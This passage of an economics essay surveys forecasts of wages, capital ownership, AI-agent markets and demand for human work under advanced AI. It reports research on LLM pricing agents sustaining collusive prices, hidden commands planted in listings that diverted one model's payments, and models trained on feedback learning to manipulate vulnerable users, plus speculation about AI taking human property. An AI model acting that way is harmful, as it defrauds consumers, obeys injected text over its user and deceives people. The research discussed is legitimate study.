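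Wages can also collapse before machines can do everything. The table shows wages in a simple version of Korinek and Suh's model, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and machines that are as productive as a worker at the tasks the machines can do. A wage of 1 is what workers would earn with no machines.

| Share of tasks that machines can do | Wage with 3 machines per worker | Wage with 9 machines per worker |
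|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.65 | 1.73 |
| 50% | 2.25 | 3.24 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 90% or more | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Automation raises wages at first because it makes the tasks that still need people more valuable. But with three machines per worker, the wage falls back to 1 once machines can do three-quarters of the tasks, because too little work is left for people alone and some of them compete directly with machines. With nine machines per worker, the wage at the same level of automation is 4. Korinek and Suh describe this as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. In one of their simulations, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but they recover once firms have built enough machines.

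In Korinek and Suh's two scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task people can, machines take over all work within 5 or 20 years. They took those dates from a 2023 estimate by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, so the timing of the collapse is an assumption of the model, not a result.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks where wages would settle in the long run. He assumes that computers can eventually do any kind of work if they have enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. No worker can then earn more than

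output from one unit of computing power × units needed to replace the worker

Hardware rent caps the wages of Hanson's ems, and the cost of computing caps human wages in the same way. If $6,000 worth of computing a year can do an accountant's job, no firm will pay a person more than that to do it. Pay stops growing while the economy keeps expanding as it adds computers, so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

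Restrepo also finds that average wages would be higher than before AGI. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse because the two results use different baselines. Restrepo compares wages with those in an economy with no computing power, which corresponds to the wage of 1 in the table. Korinek and Suh measure the fall from a peak that workers reached with the help of machines. A worker whose pay drops from 2.25 to 1 loses more than half her income, though she is no worse off than she would have been without machines.

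Wages stay above Restrepo's baseline because workers could always withdraw and produce for one another what they produced before, so the wider economy has to pay them at least that much. This holds only if they still have the land, energy and materials they had before. If data centres outbid farms for land and electricity, withdrawing would not restore the old standard of living.

Restrepo's figures suggest that the labour share could take a long time to vanish. He estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and he uses a 2023 estimate of 10^21 for all the world's computers. Those computers would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, and matching 8 billion would take 16 to 23 doublings of the world's computing power. But AI may need far less computing power than a brain does for a particular job, as a calculator does for arithmetic. Wages would then be lower, and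 the labour share would fall sooner.

### Whether owners would keep what they own

People who cannot live on wages have to live on what they own or what others give them. Hanson hoped that people would live like retirees in the em economy. They would own almost everything at the start, so they could grow rich as the economy doubled, although Baum notes that Hanson thought people without property were "likely to starve". Hanson argued that ems might leave people's property alone because ems would rely on the same legal and financial systems. Baum thinks this is too optimistic. If ems are much smarter than people and strongly driven by profit, he expects them to trick or threaten people out of their wealth.

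Caplan made the risk concrete. If fast ems live through about a hundred generations in a calendar year, and each generation has a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property, the chance that it happens within the year is

1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39 percent

Hanson answered that "a reasonable hope" is quite different from "don't worry". After debating Hanson in October 2016, Caplan reported on Econlib that Hanson saw a 30 percent chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year of their creation. Hanson replied that he had meant at most 30 percent.

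The assumption that owners keep their property is just as important in forecasts without ems. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) revive the economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth tends to concentrate unless governments redistribute it. They think he was wrong about the past, because extra machines needed workers and so pushed up wages, which limited the concentration. Once machines can replace workers, that limit disappears. Suppose two equally rich families earn 20 percent a year on their capital, and one reinvests nine-tenths of its income while the other reinvests half. After 30 years, the first family will be eight times as rich as the second, which will have no wages to help it catch up.

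Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and close to 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution. Trammell and Patel suggest it could reach about 0.95 under full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest figure recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. The richest 1 percent of American households own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1 percent. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep worldwide tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality.

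Economist Brian Albrecht's reply, *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), argues that capital's share could rise a great deal without approaching 100 percent. It would approach 100 percent only if new machines remained worth buying no matter how many already existed. Investors want perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year for waiting, and they must also recover the machines' loss in value. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 percent of their value a year, so a chip would have to earn around 34 percent a year. If returns eventually fell below that level, capital's share might stop at 60 or 80 percent. People would still be working, and a tax on capital would lower their wages by leaving them with fewer machines. Albrecht is right that this calls for different policies from a world without wages. But a capital share of 80 percent would be about twice the top of its historical range,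 and anyone without property would still fall far behind.

Other critics doubt that present owners would remain in control. Ben Thompson, in *AI and the Human Condition* on Stratechery, finds it odd to imagine AI with such fantastic abilities still obeying the property laws of 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital* lists assumptions that Trammell and Patel leave unstated, including that people remain the main owners of capital and can still make sensible decisions about it. He expects that if AI systems are allowed to own property, they will earn the best returns and end up owning nearly all of it.

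People could also lose their position without anyone breaking the law. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares them to the landed aristocracy, who owned most of the capital and controlled politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Most of the new wealth came from factories and railways that other people built, and the aristocracy lost power even in countries that had no political revolution. Suppose people lose 1 percent of their share of wealth to AI systems each time the economy doubles. After ten doublings, they own 90 percent of an economy about a thousand times as large, so they are over 900 times as rich. After a hundred doublings, they are far richer still, but they own only 37 percent and no longer control most of the economy.

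Trammell and Patel say redistribution should get easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to reward hard work. They think voters could keep real power even when nobody needs their labour, since many people could still cause serious disruption. Jan Kulveit disagrees because he expects people's share of usable force to go to zero along with their share of capital. Mowshowitz endorses this objection.

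Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that income going to autonomous AI systems has the same effect on inequality within a country as income going to foreigners. Of the policies they survey, they favour giving everyone a share of the computers and robots, or taxing capital to pay everyone a basic income. Both would need a government that could still make the owners comply, and economists cannot use a growth model to find out whether a government could do so.

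## Markets in which AI agents trade

Hanson assumes that firms pursue profit with few mistakes when he forecasts that competition would push pay down to the cost of renting the hardware. People often don't act as economic theory assumes. If AI agents make fewer mistakes, economists may be able to forecast an economy run by AI agents better than today's.

The computer scientists Parkes and Wellman (2015) pointed out in *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* that AI researchers are trying to build the perfectly rational agent that economists had only imagined, which they called *machina economicus*. They thought AI systems might fit the idealised assumptions of economics better than people do. They were mainly interested in designing rules for markets of machines, but their idea also suggests that economic forecasts should become more accurate as machines replace people in markets.

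### What "rational" means

An agent is rational in this sense if it chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how well an outcome meets the agent's goals. Suppose a seller who cares only about profit pays $10 a unit for its stock and expects to sell 100 units at $15 or 60 at $20. Its expected profit is $500 at the lower price and $600 at the higher one, so a rational seller charges $20. A rational agent's goals need not be good. In an interview with Harvard's engineering school, Parkes described rationality as an idea that AI and economics share, since researchers in both fields ask what an agent's objectives are and what it knows about the world.

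Theory predicts behavior most precisely when an agent's best action doesn't depend on what others do. In a one-off sealed auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to them, whatever the others bid. People in laboratory experiments often bid more than that, but rational AI agents would not, so a forecaster who knew what the item was worth to each agent could predict the price exactly.

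Language models have moved towards this ideal, at least when they act alone. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested several models by having each set prices for a firm with no competitors, without showing it how demand worked. GPT-4 found a nearly optimal price within 100 rounds in all three of its runs. The older GPT-3.5 never settled on one.

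When there are several agents, each agent's best action usually depends on what the others do. Economists then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

### Agents that shop

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, simulated whole markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by a language-model agent. In the restaurant version, a customer wanted one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent searched for restaurants, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. The order was worth twice the average price of the dishes if it met every requirement and nothing otherwise, in which case the customer lost the money.

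When the search tool returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest total gain customers could have achieved. Results got worse with an ordinary search tool and longer lists. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Apart from the extra reading time, a longer list can't hurt a rational shopper, who can ignore the extra entries.

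The agents also accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time, and rarely the third, although their instructions were to find the lowest price that met every requirement. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, so restaurants in such a market would gain more from replying faster than from improving their food.

Better models may not behave this way, but the Microsoft results only partly support this. The researchers put fake awards, invented reviews and hidden commands into some restaurants' descriptions. These had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas the hidden commands often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments. But in some tests Sonnet 4.5 still took the first offer every time.

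### Agents that share

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested later models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, on 77 scenarios in which several people needed the same limited resource. It compared a single agent acting for everyone with a team of agents, one for each person, that could message each other. The table shows how close the two Claude models came to the best possible result. For the clinic, it shows how often they booked an urgent patient in time and also rebooked the patient who lost their slot.

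| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for changes to a program | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Appointments at a full clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In a fourth setting, where groups ordered food or booked trips, a single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often as a team did. Teams of Opus 5, the stronger of the two models, did better than teams of Sonnet 5 in all three settings in the table. But in two of those settings, working in teams lowered Opus 5's performance more than Sonnet 5's.

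Some of this loss might remain even if every agent were perfectly rational, because the users wanted different things and an agent that cares only about its own user has little reason to leave computing time for someone else's more important job. But many of the failures also hurt the agent's own user. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 agents to 16, the percentage of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked urgent patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

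Fairly simple changes fixed several of these problems. Three extra instructions, including one to book before ending the call, raised Opus 5's success rate at the clinic from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, well above the rate for a single agent without them. In the group orders, agents often paid before reading messages from the other agents. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 orders with software that blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent honoured the request, compared with 46 percent in a plain rerun. Better models may well stop making mistakes that a few sentences of instruction can prevent, so a forecast that treats these mistakes as permanent features of AI markets would probably be wrong.

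### High prices without an agreement

The pricing experiments are harder to dismiss as mistakes. In their main experiment, Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. After each round, each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating. Prices settled above the competitive level (the Nash equilibrium of a single round), and in some runs exceeded the price a monopolist would charge.

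The wording of the instructions had a large effect on prices, which were higher when the instructions warned against actions that "undermine profitability" than when they mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The agents already had this information about prices, so the wording seems to have changed what they focused on. When the researchers rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. This suggests that trying to avoid price wars was one cause of the high prices.

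A February 2026 repeat of the experiment used GPT-5.2 with the instructions that had produced the higher prices. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Each firm earned about 22 percent more than it would have at the competitive price. The agents' goal was profit, so the high prices are hard to call a mistake.

Other models behave differently in similar markets. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) ran the two-firm experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices were above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the first set of instructions and 29 percent with the second. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested markets of four firms that all used the same inexpensive model. Claude firms captured 79 percent of the extra profit available to a monopoly, Gemini firms 72 percent and DeepSeek firms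 24 percent. GPT firms captured none because their prices drifted so high that they lost too many customers, which looks like a mistake.

### A market with two stable prices

Even agents that never make mistakes can end up with either high or low prices. Lee's market has a competitive price of $1.33 and a monopoly price of $2.05, if we treat its units as dollars. Suppose the four firms can charge only those prices or $1.50. Lee's demand formula gives one firm these profits per round for every 100 potential customers:

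| The firm's own price | All three rivals charge $1.33 | All three rivals charge $2.05 |
|---|---|---|
| $1.33 | $8 | $27 |
| $1.50 | $7 | $34 |
| $2.05 | $2 | $20 |

If the firms compete only once, high prices are unstable, because a firm whose rivals charge $2.05 can raise its profit from $20 to $34 by cutting its price to $1.50. If all four firms charge $1.33, none can gain by changing its price.

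Now suppose they meet every round, with no known end. Each firm charges $2.05 until somebody charges less, and from then on they all charge $1.33. A firm that cuts its price earns $34 once and $8 in every later round. Let δ be the value today of a dollar of profit next round. The total values are

keep the high price: 20 / (1 − δ)

cut the price: 34 + 8δ / (1 − δ)

With δ = 0.9, keeping the high price is worth $200 and cutting it is worth $106, so no firm wants to cut. With δ = 0.5, the values are $40 and $42, so each firm would cut. Firms can sustain the high price only if δ is at least 14/26, or about 0.54. The threat to charge $1.33 forever is believable because no firm could gain by charging a different price while the others charged $1.33.

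But low prices are also stable at δ = 0.9. If each firm expects the others to charge $1.33 whatever happens, a firm that raises its price to $2.05 earns $2 instead of $8 and gains nothing in later rounds. A price of $1.50 can also be stable. Perfectly rational firms could therefore earn $8 or $20 a round in the same market, depending on what they expect of one another.

Under the folk theorem, a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria if players are patient enough and can see what the others do. Real firms are usually patient enough. A firm that changes prices weekly and discounts future profit at 10 percent a year has a weekly discount factor (δ) of about 0.998. More capable agents might also notice a rival's price cut sooner, which would make high prices easier to sustain without ruling out low ones. Greater rationality could therefore leave the outcome as hard to predict as before,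 or harder.

### What decides between them

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, call the theory of repeated games "an existence theory, not a selection theory", meaning that it identifies possible outcomes without predicting which will occur. In their experiments, firms sold identical goods and the cheapest seller won all the customers. Agents that saw a full list of recent prices, including their rival's, and set a new price every round could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that saw only a summary of their own profits, and chose a mix of prices every 25 rounds, moved towards the competitive price. To predict prices, an economist would have needed to know how each firm had set up its software, as well as the firms' costs, customers and goals.

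Agents can also fail to coordinate when they would all gain from it. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents saw the same record and had to decide separately which resource to request. Groups using a model called Sol completed an average of 6.00 of eight jobs. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent in a group received a different number, and fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Identical agents with identical information tend to make the same choice. The different numbers gave them a way to choose different resources, although theory does not specify which agent should do what.

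Theory is better at predicting the direction of a change. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a model like the four-firm game above to predict that high prices would be harder to sustain if one seller was less patient or less informed than the other. It then tested this prediction with agents based on DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
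|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two short-sighted | about 0% |
| Two, one with less market data | 7% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

Both predictions held, and five sellers competed much harder than two, as economists would expect. The result for three sellers was an exception. Instructions also have an effect only if they change the agents' goals enough. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents only that profit now is better than profit later, the average price hardly changed (1.685 against 1.689).

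Market designers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing rules that leave only one sensible strategy, as in a one-off auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. This is the strongest part of Parkes and Wellman's case. Such rules help much less when the same bidders meet repeatedly, because they can learn to take turns winning at low prices.

### Simulation as a forecasting method

When theory allows many outcomes, a simulation can show which one a given set of agents reaches. It can also reveal behaviour that theorists might not think to include in a model, such as agents rushing to accept the first offer. Researchers can rewind a simulated market, change one sentence in an agent's notes and run it again, which is impossible with a real market. A marketplace operator could also use simulations to test a new rule before customers' money is at stake.

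Experiments with existing agents may be a poor guide to markets of more capable ones. A forecast based on the GPT-4 experiments from the winter of 2023–24 would have correctly predicted that GPT-5.2 would charge more than the competitive price, but it would have been badly wrong about some of Lee's markets, where firms captured anywhere from none to 79 percent of monopoly profit, depending on the model. As in the Lucas critique, an agent's behaviour may change when the conditions that produced it change, and each new model changes those conditions.

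Mixing models makes prediction harder still. Lee found that two GPT firms out of four were enough to stop prices from settling. In mixed markets, Gemini firms tended to lead prices up, but DeepSeek firms charged slightly less and collected more of the profit. Real firms would notice this and might switch to DeepSeek. If they all did, prices could fall, since firms in DeepSeek-only markets captured just 24 percent of the extra profit. A simulation in which each firm keeps the same model throughout would not show this shift. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their market, where agents could not learn from earlier transactions.

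Simulated agents can also take only the actions that researchers allow. Lee's agents could choose a price between 0 and 5, whereas a real firm's agent might propose a merger, sign an exclusive contract with a supplier or find a gap in competition law. A researcher can't guess the missing strategies, just as a weak chess player can't write down Deep Blue's moves. Adding options also takes more computation. Paliskara and colleagues report that running 74 of their scenarios once with Opus 5 teams took about 3.4 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

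Forecasters can reduce the risk by running the same market with a range of models, from weak to strong, and checking which results change. In Microsoft's tests, stronger models generally resisted fake reviews better, so a forecaster might expect resistance to keep improving. The preference for first offers showed no such trend. The effect of patience on prices is a safer basis for a forecast than either, because the theoretical reason for it does not depend on the quirks of a particular model.

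## Whether people will still pay for human work

AI agents may come to do much of the world's buying and selling, but they will buy on behalf of people, so demand will still depend on what people want. One optimistic forecast is that as AI makes most things cheap, people will spend more of their money on goods and services they value because a person provides them, and that this spending will keep many people in work. This forecast depends almost entirely on what people will want.

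The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls this part of the economy the relational sector. It includes nurses, teachers, therapists, childcare workers, live performers and bespoke tailors. Imas sees Starbucks as an early sign of continuing demand for human work. Machines have been able to make coffee for years, and the company tried running its cafes with fewer workers. Its managers then decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store.

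### Rising incomes change what people buy

Imas starts from farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today. Food became cheap, but people could eat only so much of it, so they spent the savings on manufactured goods and later on services. Part of this shift came from the fall in the relative price of food, but cheap food also made people richer, and richer people want different things. Imas cites an estimate by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri that rising incomes explain over 75 percent of such shifts.

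The strength of this effect depends on the income elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1 percent. Suppose a household spends a fifth of its income on human services, with an elasticity of 1.5. If its income doubles, that share rises to 28 percent, and if its income quadruples, to 40 percent. The elasticity has to fall eventually, because if it stayed at 1.5, the household would be spending everything on human services at 25 times its original income.

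In 2022, the richest fifth of US households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth. The gap was wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas expects demand for human services to keep growing, partly because people want things that others don't have, and that desire is hard to satisfy.

### From spending to wages

Suppose machines do all other work, including building more machines. A quarter of output goes into investment, and workers receive 80 cents of each dollar that people spend on human services, with the rest paying for premises and equipment. Then

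labour share = 0.75 × 0.8 × share of consumer spending on human services

The table compares the resulting wage bill with today's, taking today's labour share as 60 percent.

| Share of consumer spending on human services | Labour share | Wage bill if the economy is 3 times as large | Wage bill if it is 10 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 1.5 times today's | 5 times today's |
| 20% | 12% | 0.6 times | 2 times |
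| 5% | 3% | 0.15 times | 0.5 times |

If people spend a fifth of their money on services performed by humans, total pay could fall by 40 percent or double, depending on how much the economy grows. Imas accepts that the labour share may shrink, and claims only that the relational sector will remain a substantial part of the economy. Workers whose pay doubled could buy far more machine-made goods, but on average no more of one another's time, because they would have no more hours to sell.

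### New goods

The economist Philip Trammell disputes the forecast in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He first shows how strong the case for human work can look. Suppose people's satisfaction is

N × (1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods, L is the quantity of human services, and N is the most satisfaction that any amount of machine-made goods can give. Prices depend on how much buyers value one more unit. With L fixed at 1, the share of spending that goes to human services is then:

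| Machine-made goods (K) | If N stays at 10 | If N grows in step with K |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 9% |
| 50 | 52% | 2% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% |

When N stays at 10, machine-made goods can give people up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services can. People still end up spending nearly all their money on human services, because they have had enough of the machine-made goods. When inventors keep raising N by creating new kinds of goods, the share of spending that goes to human services falls almost to zero.

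Trammell thinks rising N fits history better. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. The whole arts, entertainment and recreation sector now makes up 1.1 percent of US GDP, and its wages make up less than 0.6 percent. Trammell also cites Joachim Hubmer's finding that richer American households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, although the labour share fell as the country grew richer. Comparing rich and poor households in one year is therefore a poor way to predict what everyone will buy when they are richer, because it leaves out goods that nobody has invented yet.

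A shortage of time could also limit demand for human work. A passenger who prefers driverless taxis won't take one with a driver even if it is free, and someone with a superb machine-made film to watch may not want to spend the evening at a play.

In an interview with Patel, Imas replied that performers are the wrong comparison. Machines might do a doctor's paperwork and diagnosis, yet patients might still pay more for a person to explain the results and comfort them. He counts nearly 50 million Americans working in relational sectors. But many of them have jobs because no machine can yet do the work, so we can infer little from that number about how many patients or parents would pay extra for a person once a machine can. Imas said the data needed to settle this do not exist, and he proposes asking people to price the same service with and without a person doing each task.

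### Prices for human and AI work

When researchers ask, most people say they favour human work. In the survey for *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent said they would pay more for creative work by a person. Columbia Business School describes a 2023 study in which people valued art 62 percent lower when it was labelled as AI-made.

Experiments with real money have found a much smaller premium for human work. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the beginning of a story by GPT-4. Half believed that Jason Brown had written it, and the others knew it was by ChatGPT. Those who knew rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, but the two groups differed by only 0.2 cents in how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending. Even among the 36.6 percent who said they would pay more for human writing, the label had no significant effect on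 payment.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a market for simple computer games with 1,025 participants. Some participants designed games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent, and an AI also designed games without human help. Buyers offered more for the AI's games, even when the human designers were creative professionals. They offered 6.8 cents more when they did not know who had designed each game and 6.0 cents more when they did, and the 0.8-cent difference is well within chance. But AI wrote the code for every game, so the experiment tested whether people would pay for human ideas. Buyers also played each game for only about a minute.

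People may pay more for human work when they buy a unique object. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid real money for art prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44 percent more when it was the only copy, and an AI-made print 21 percent more. These figures measure the value of exclusivity rather than of human authorship, but Imas told Patel that bidders also valued a unique human print much more than a unique AI print. He also told Patel that the number of copies made no difference for AI prints, which is inconsistent with the 21 percent figure.

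It is unclear whether the preference for human work fades as people get used to AI. Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 experiments between March 2023 and June 2024 (*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*). People rated writing 6.2 percent lower on average when they learned that AI was involved, and nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced the penalty (Michigan Ross, *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*). Readers were just as harsh when they believed a person had used AI as a tool (Dolan, 2026, *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*). If patients reacted this way, a doctor who relied heavily on AI might lose some of the premium that Imas expects.

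More recently, *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that labels had no reliable effect on how much people enjoyed short fiction, though readers assumed the human stories had taken far longer to write. The penalty may be fading, but the studies used different stories and questions. Abel and Johnson found no difference between people who were more and less familiar with AI.

### Care, teaching and companionship

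A patient or a lonely person may want someone's attention as well as a result. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Matan Rubin and colleagues gave people AI-written replies to their emotional troubles. Across nine studies, the 6,282 participants found the replies more supportive when they believed a person had written them, and they consistently chose a human when they wanted emotional engagement. This is better evidence for Imas's argument than the experiments on stories and games, but choosing a human in a study is a much smaller commitment than paying a therapist every week.

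Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge found in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that people would pay less for medical care from a machine than from a human, mainly because they feared a machine would overlook what was unusual about them. This fear is about the quality of care, so it could disappear if patients found that AI noticed more than their doctor did.

The main evidence that people will keep paying for human teachers is how much rich families spend on education. But these families have never been able to choose an equally good machine, and they may be paying for their children's classmates as much as for the teachers.

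### When buyers cannot tell

A preference for human work supports wages only if buyers can recognise the work. In a 2024 online test, more than 11,000 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made, and the median person got 60 percent right. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that people believed their favourite picture was human-made 77 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent when other people judged the same pictures. Even among those who disliked AI art most, at least a third chose an AI-made favourite and believed it was human-made. Sellers of AI pictures could therefore collect the premium that buyers mean to pay for human work.

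Human artists could also lose the premium altogether. Suppose a buyer would pay $100 for a portrait by a person and $20 for one by a machine, but half of the portraits sold as human-made come from machines. If the buyer can't tell them apart, she will offer about $60. Artists who need $80 to cover their time will stop selling, which raises the share of machine-made portraits and lowers the next buyer's offer.

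Some buyers already ask for proof that a person made the work. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) describes online communities for commissioning digital art, where artists can use sketches, unfinished versions or a demonstration of skill to support the claim that they made a piece themselves. The forecast that people will still pay for human work is safer for in-person jobs such as nursing or making coffee, when customers can see who is doing the work.

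AI shopping agents might favour work labelled as human more strongly than their owners do. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) compared 556 people with 13 AI models as judges of literary passages. The bias towards passages labelled as human was 13.7 percentage points among the people and 34.3 among the models. An agent choosing a novel might therefore pay for human authorship even if its owner cares little about it.

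### Whether tastes can be forecast

These experiments measured the tastes of people who mostly grew up without capable AI. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) that economists should treat tastes as stable and explain changes in behaviour by prices, incomes and skills. In their account, a woman who listens to more opera every year has the same taste for musical enjoyment she always had, but practice has taught her to get more of it from each hour.

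By the same reasoning, someone who talks to an AI companion for years may get better at talking to it and worse at putting up with moody friends. Human company then takes more effort, so they seek less of it, even though their underlying tastes haven't changed. Forecasters could try to predict this from the price of AI companions and the time people spend with them. But nobody can directly measure a skill at enjoying things, so an economist can explain almost any change in behavior afterwards by supposing that the skill rose or fell.

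Samuel Bowles argued in *Endogenous Preferences* (1998) that markets, workplaces and other institutions change what people value. He drew on research by the sociologist Melvin Kohn, who found that parents who use their own judgement at work tend to value independence in their children, while closely supervised parents put more weight on obedience. If AI took over most jobs, work would no longer shape parents' values in this way, and their children might want different things.

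Collier, in *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, looks for precedents in groups whose standing did not come from work, including French courtiers, rich women in a Midwestern city in the 1980s, and Italian American families in 1950s Boston. All of them cared intensely about family and belonging to the right group. Most of the rich women spent their time raising money for charities, and about a third disliked it but felt it was necessary. A society without jobs might create demands that no current survey would reveal. These are only a few cases, though, and Collier warns that the courtiers' habits came from centuries of feudal custom.

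Changing tastes can still be predictable. If economists knew how much a given kind of work changes people's values, they could forecast the effect of losing it, as they forecast the effect of a tax. But they have measured few such effects, and an economy without most of today's jobs would be very different from the ones in which they measured them.

The philosopher L. A. Paul describes a more personal obstacle in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Someone who has never had a child can't know what being a parent will be like for her, and becoming one may change her priorities. A forecaster is in a better position than she is, because he can ask thousands of parents how they changed and predict the average. He can't do this for an economy where machines do nearly all the work,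 because nobody has lived in one yet.

### AI that shapes wants

Parenthood and jobs change people in no intended direction, but an AI system may be rewarded for changing them in a particular way. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) models people whose preferences change over time and can depend on what an AI does. It shows that a system trained as if preferences were fixed may have an incentive to change them. If the system is rewarded for a user's satisfaction, it can increase its reward by giving her what she wants or by making her want something easier to provide.

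Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested a related danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users could be manipulated, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the others. A company that checked average conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

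Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 British adults in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). Training a model for persuasion raised its effect on people's political opinions by as much as 51 percent, but methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The newest of those models are now well over a year old. Changing someone's opinion about housing policy is also different from changing what they want, and a short conversation is a poor test of how years with an AI companion might affect them.

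Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked more directly at values in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations carried a severe risk of distorting someone's beliefs, values or actions. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, so training a model on ratings could make the problem worse. The researchers could not see whether anyone's values changed afterwards.

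Demand for human work will depend partly on how companies train their AI systems, because those systems can change what customers prefer. A firm that sells AI companions gains if its customers come to prefer them to friends, therapists or music teachers, while a firm that sells bookings with human therapists gains if customers come to prefer humans. Even an economist who knew today's tastes perfectly would have to predict which of these firms would be better at changing them.

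### Whose preferences count

If people's wants change, it is also unclear what would count as a good outcome. Suppose Ana spends her evenings singing in a choir with a paid teacher. Over a year, an AI companion persuades her to spend them talking to it instead, and her preferences change too. The table shows how she would rate each life out of 10.

| Standard | Choir, preferences unchanged | Companion, preferences changed |
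|---|---|---|
| Her earlier preferences | 8 | 5 |
| Her preferences while living that life | 8 | 9 |
| Her later preferences | 4 | 9 |

Judging by Ana's earlier preferences protects her from manipulation, but it also treats as a loss any change she would have rejected in advance, even if she is later glad of it. By this standard, an evening at the opera is wasted on a man who loves opera at fifty but despised it at twenty. An economist would likewise have to judge life in 2050 by the tastes of 2026.

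Judging by her later preferences avoids that problem but rewards anyone who can make people easy to please. The economist Amartya Sen objected to measuring welfare by satisfaction for a similar reason. People in lasting poverty may learn to want very little, so their contentment does not show that they have enough. Judging each year by the preferences Ana holds at the time still favours the companion, and it assumes that a 9 from Ana after her preferences changed means more satisfaction than an 8 from before.

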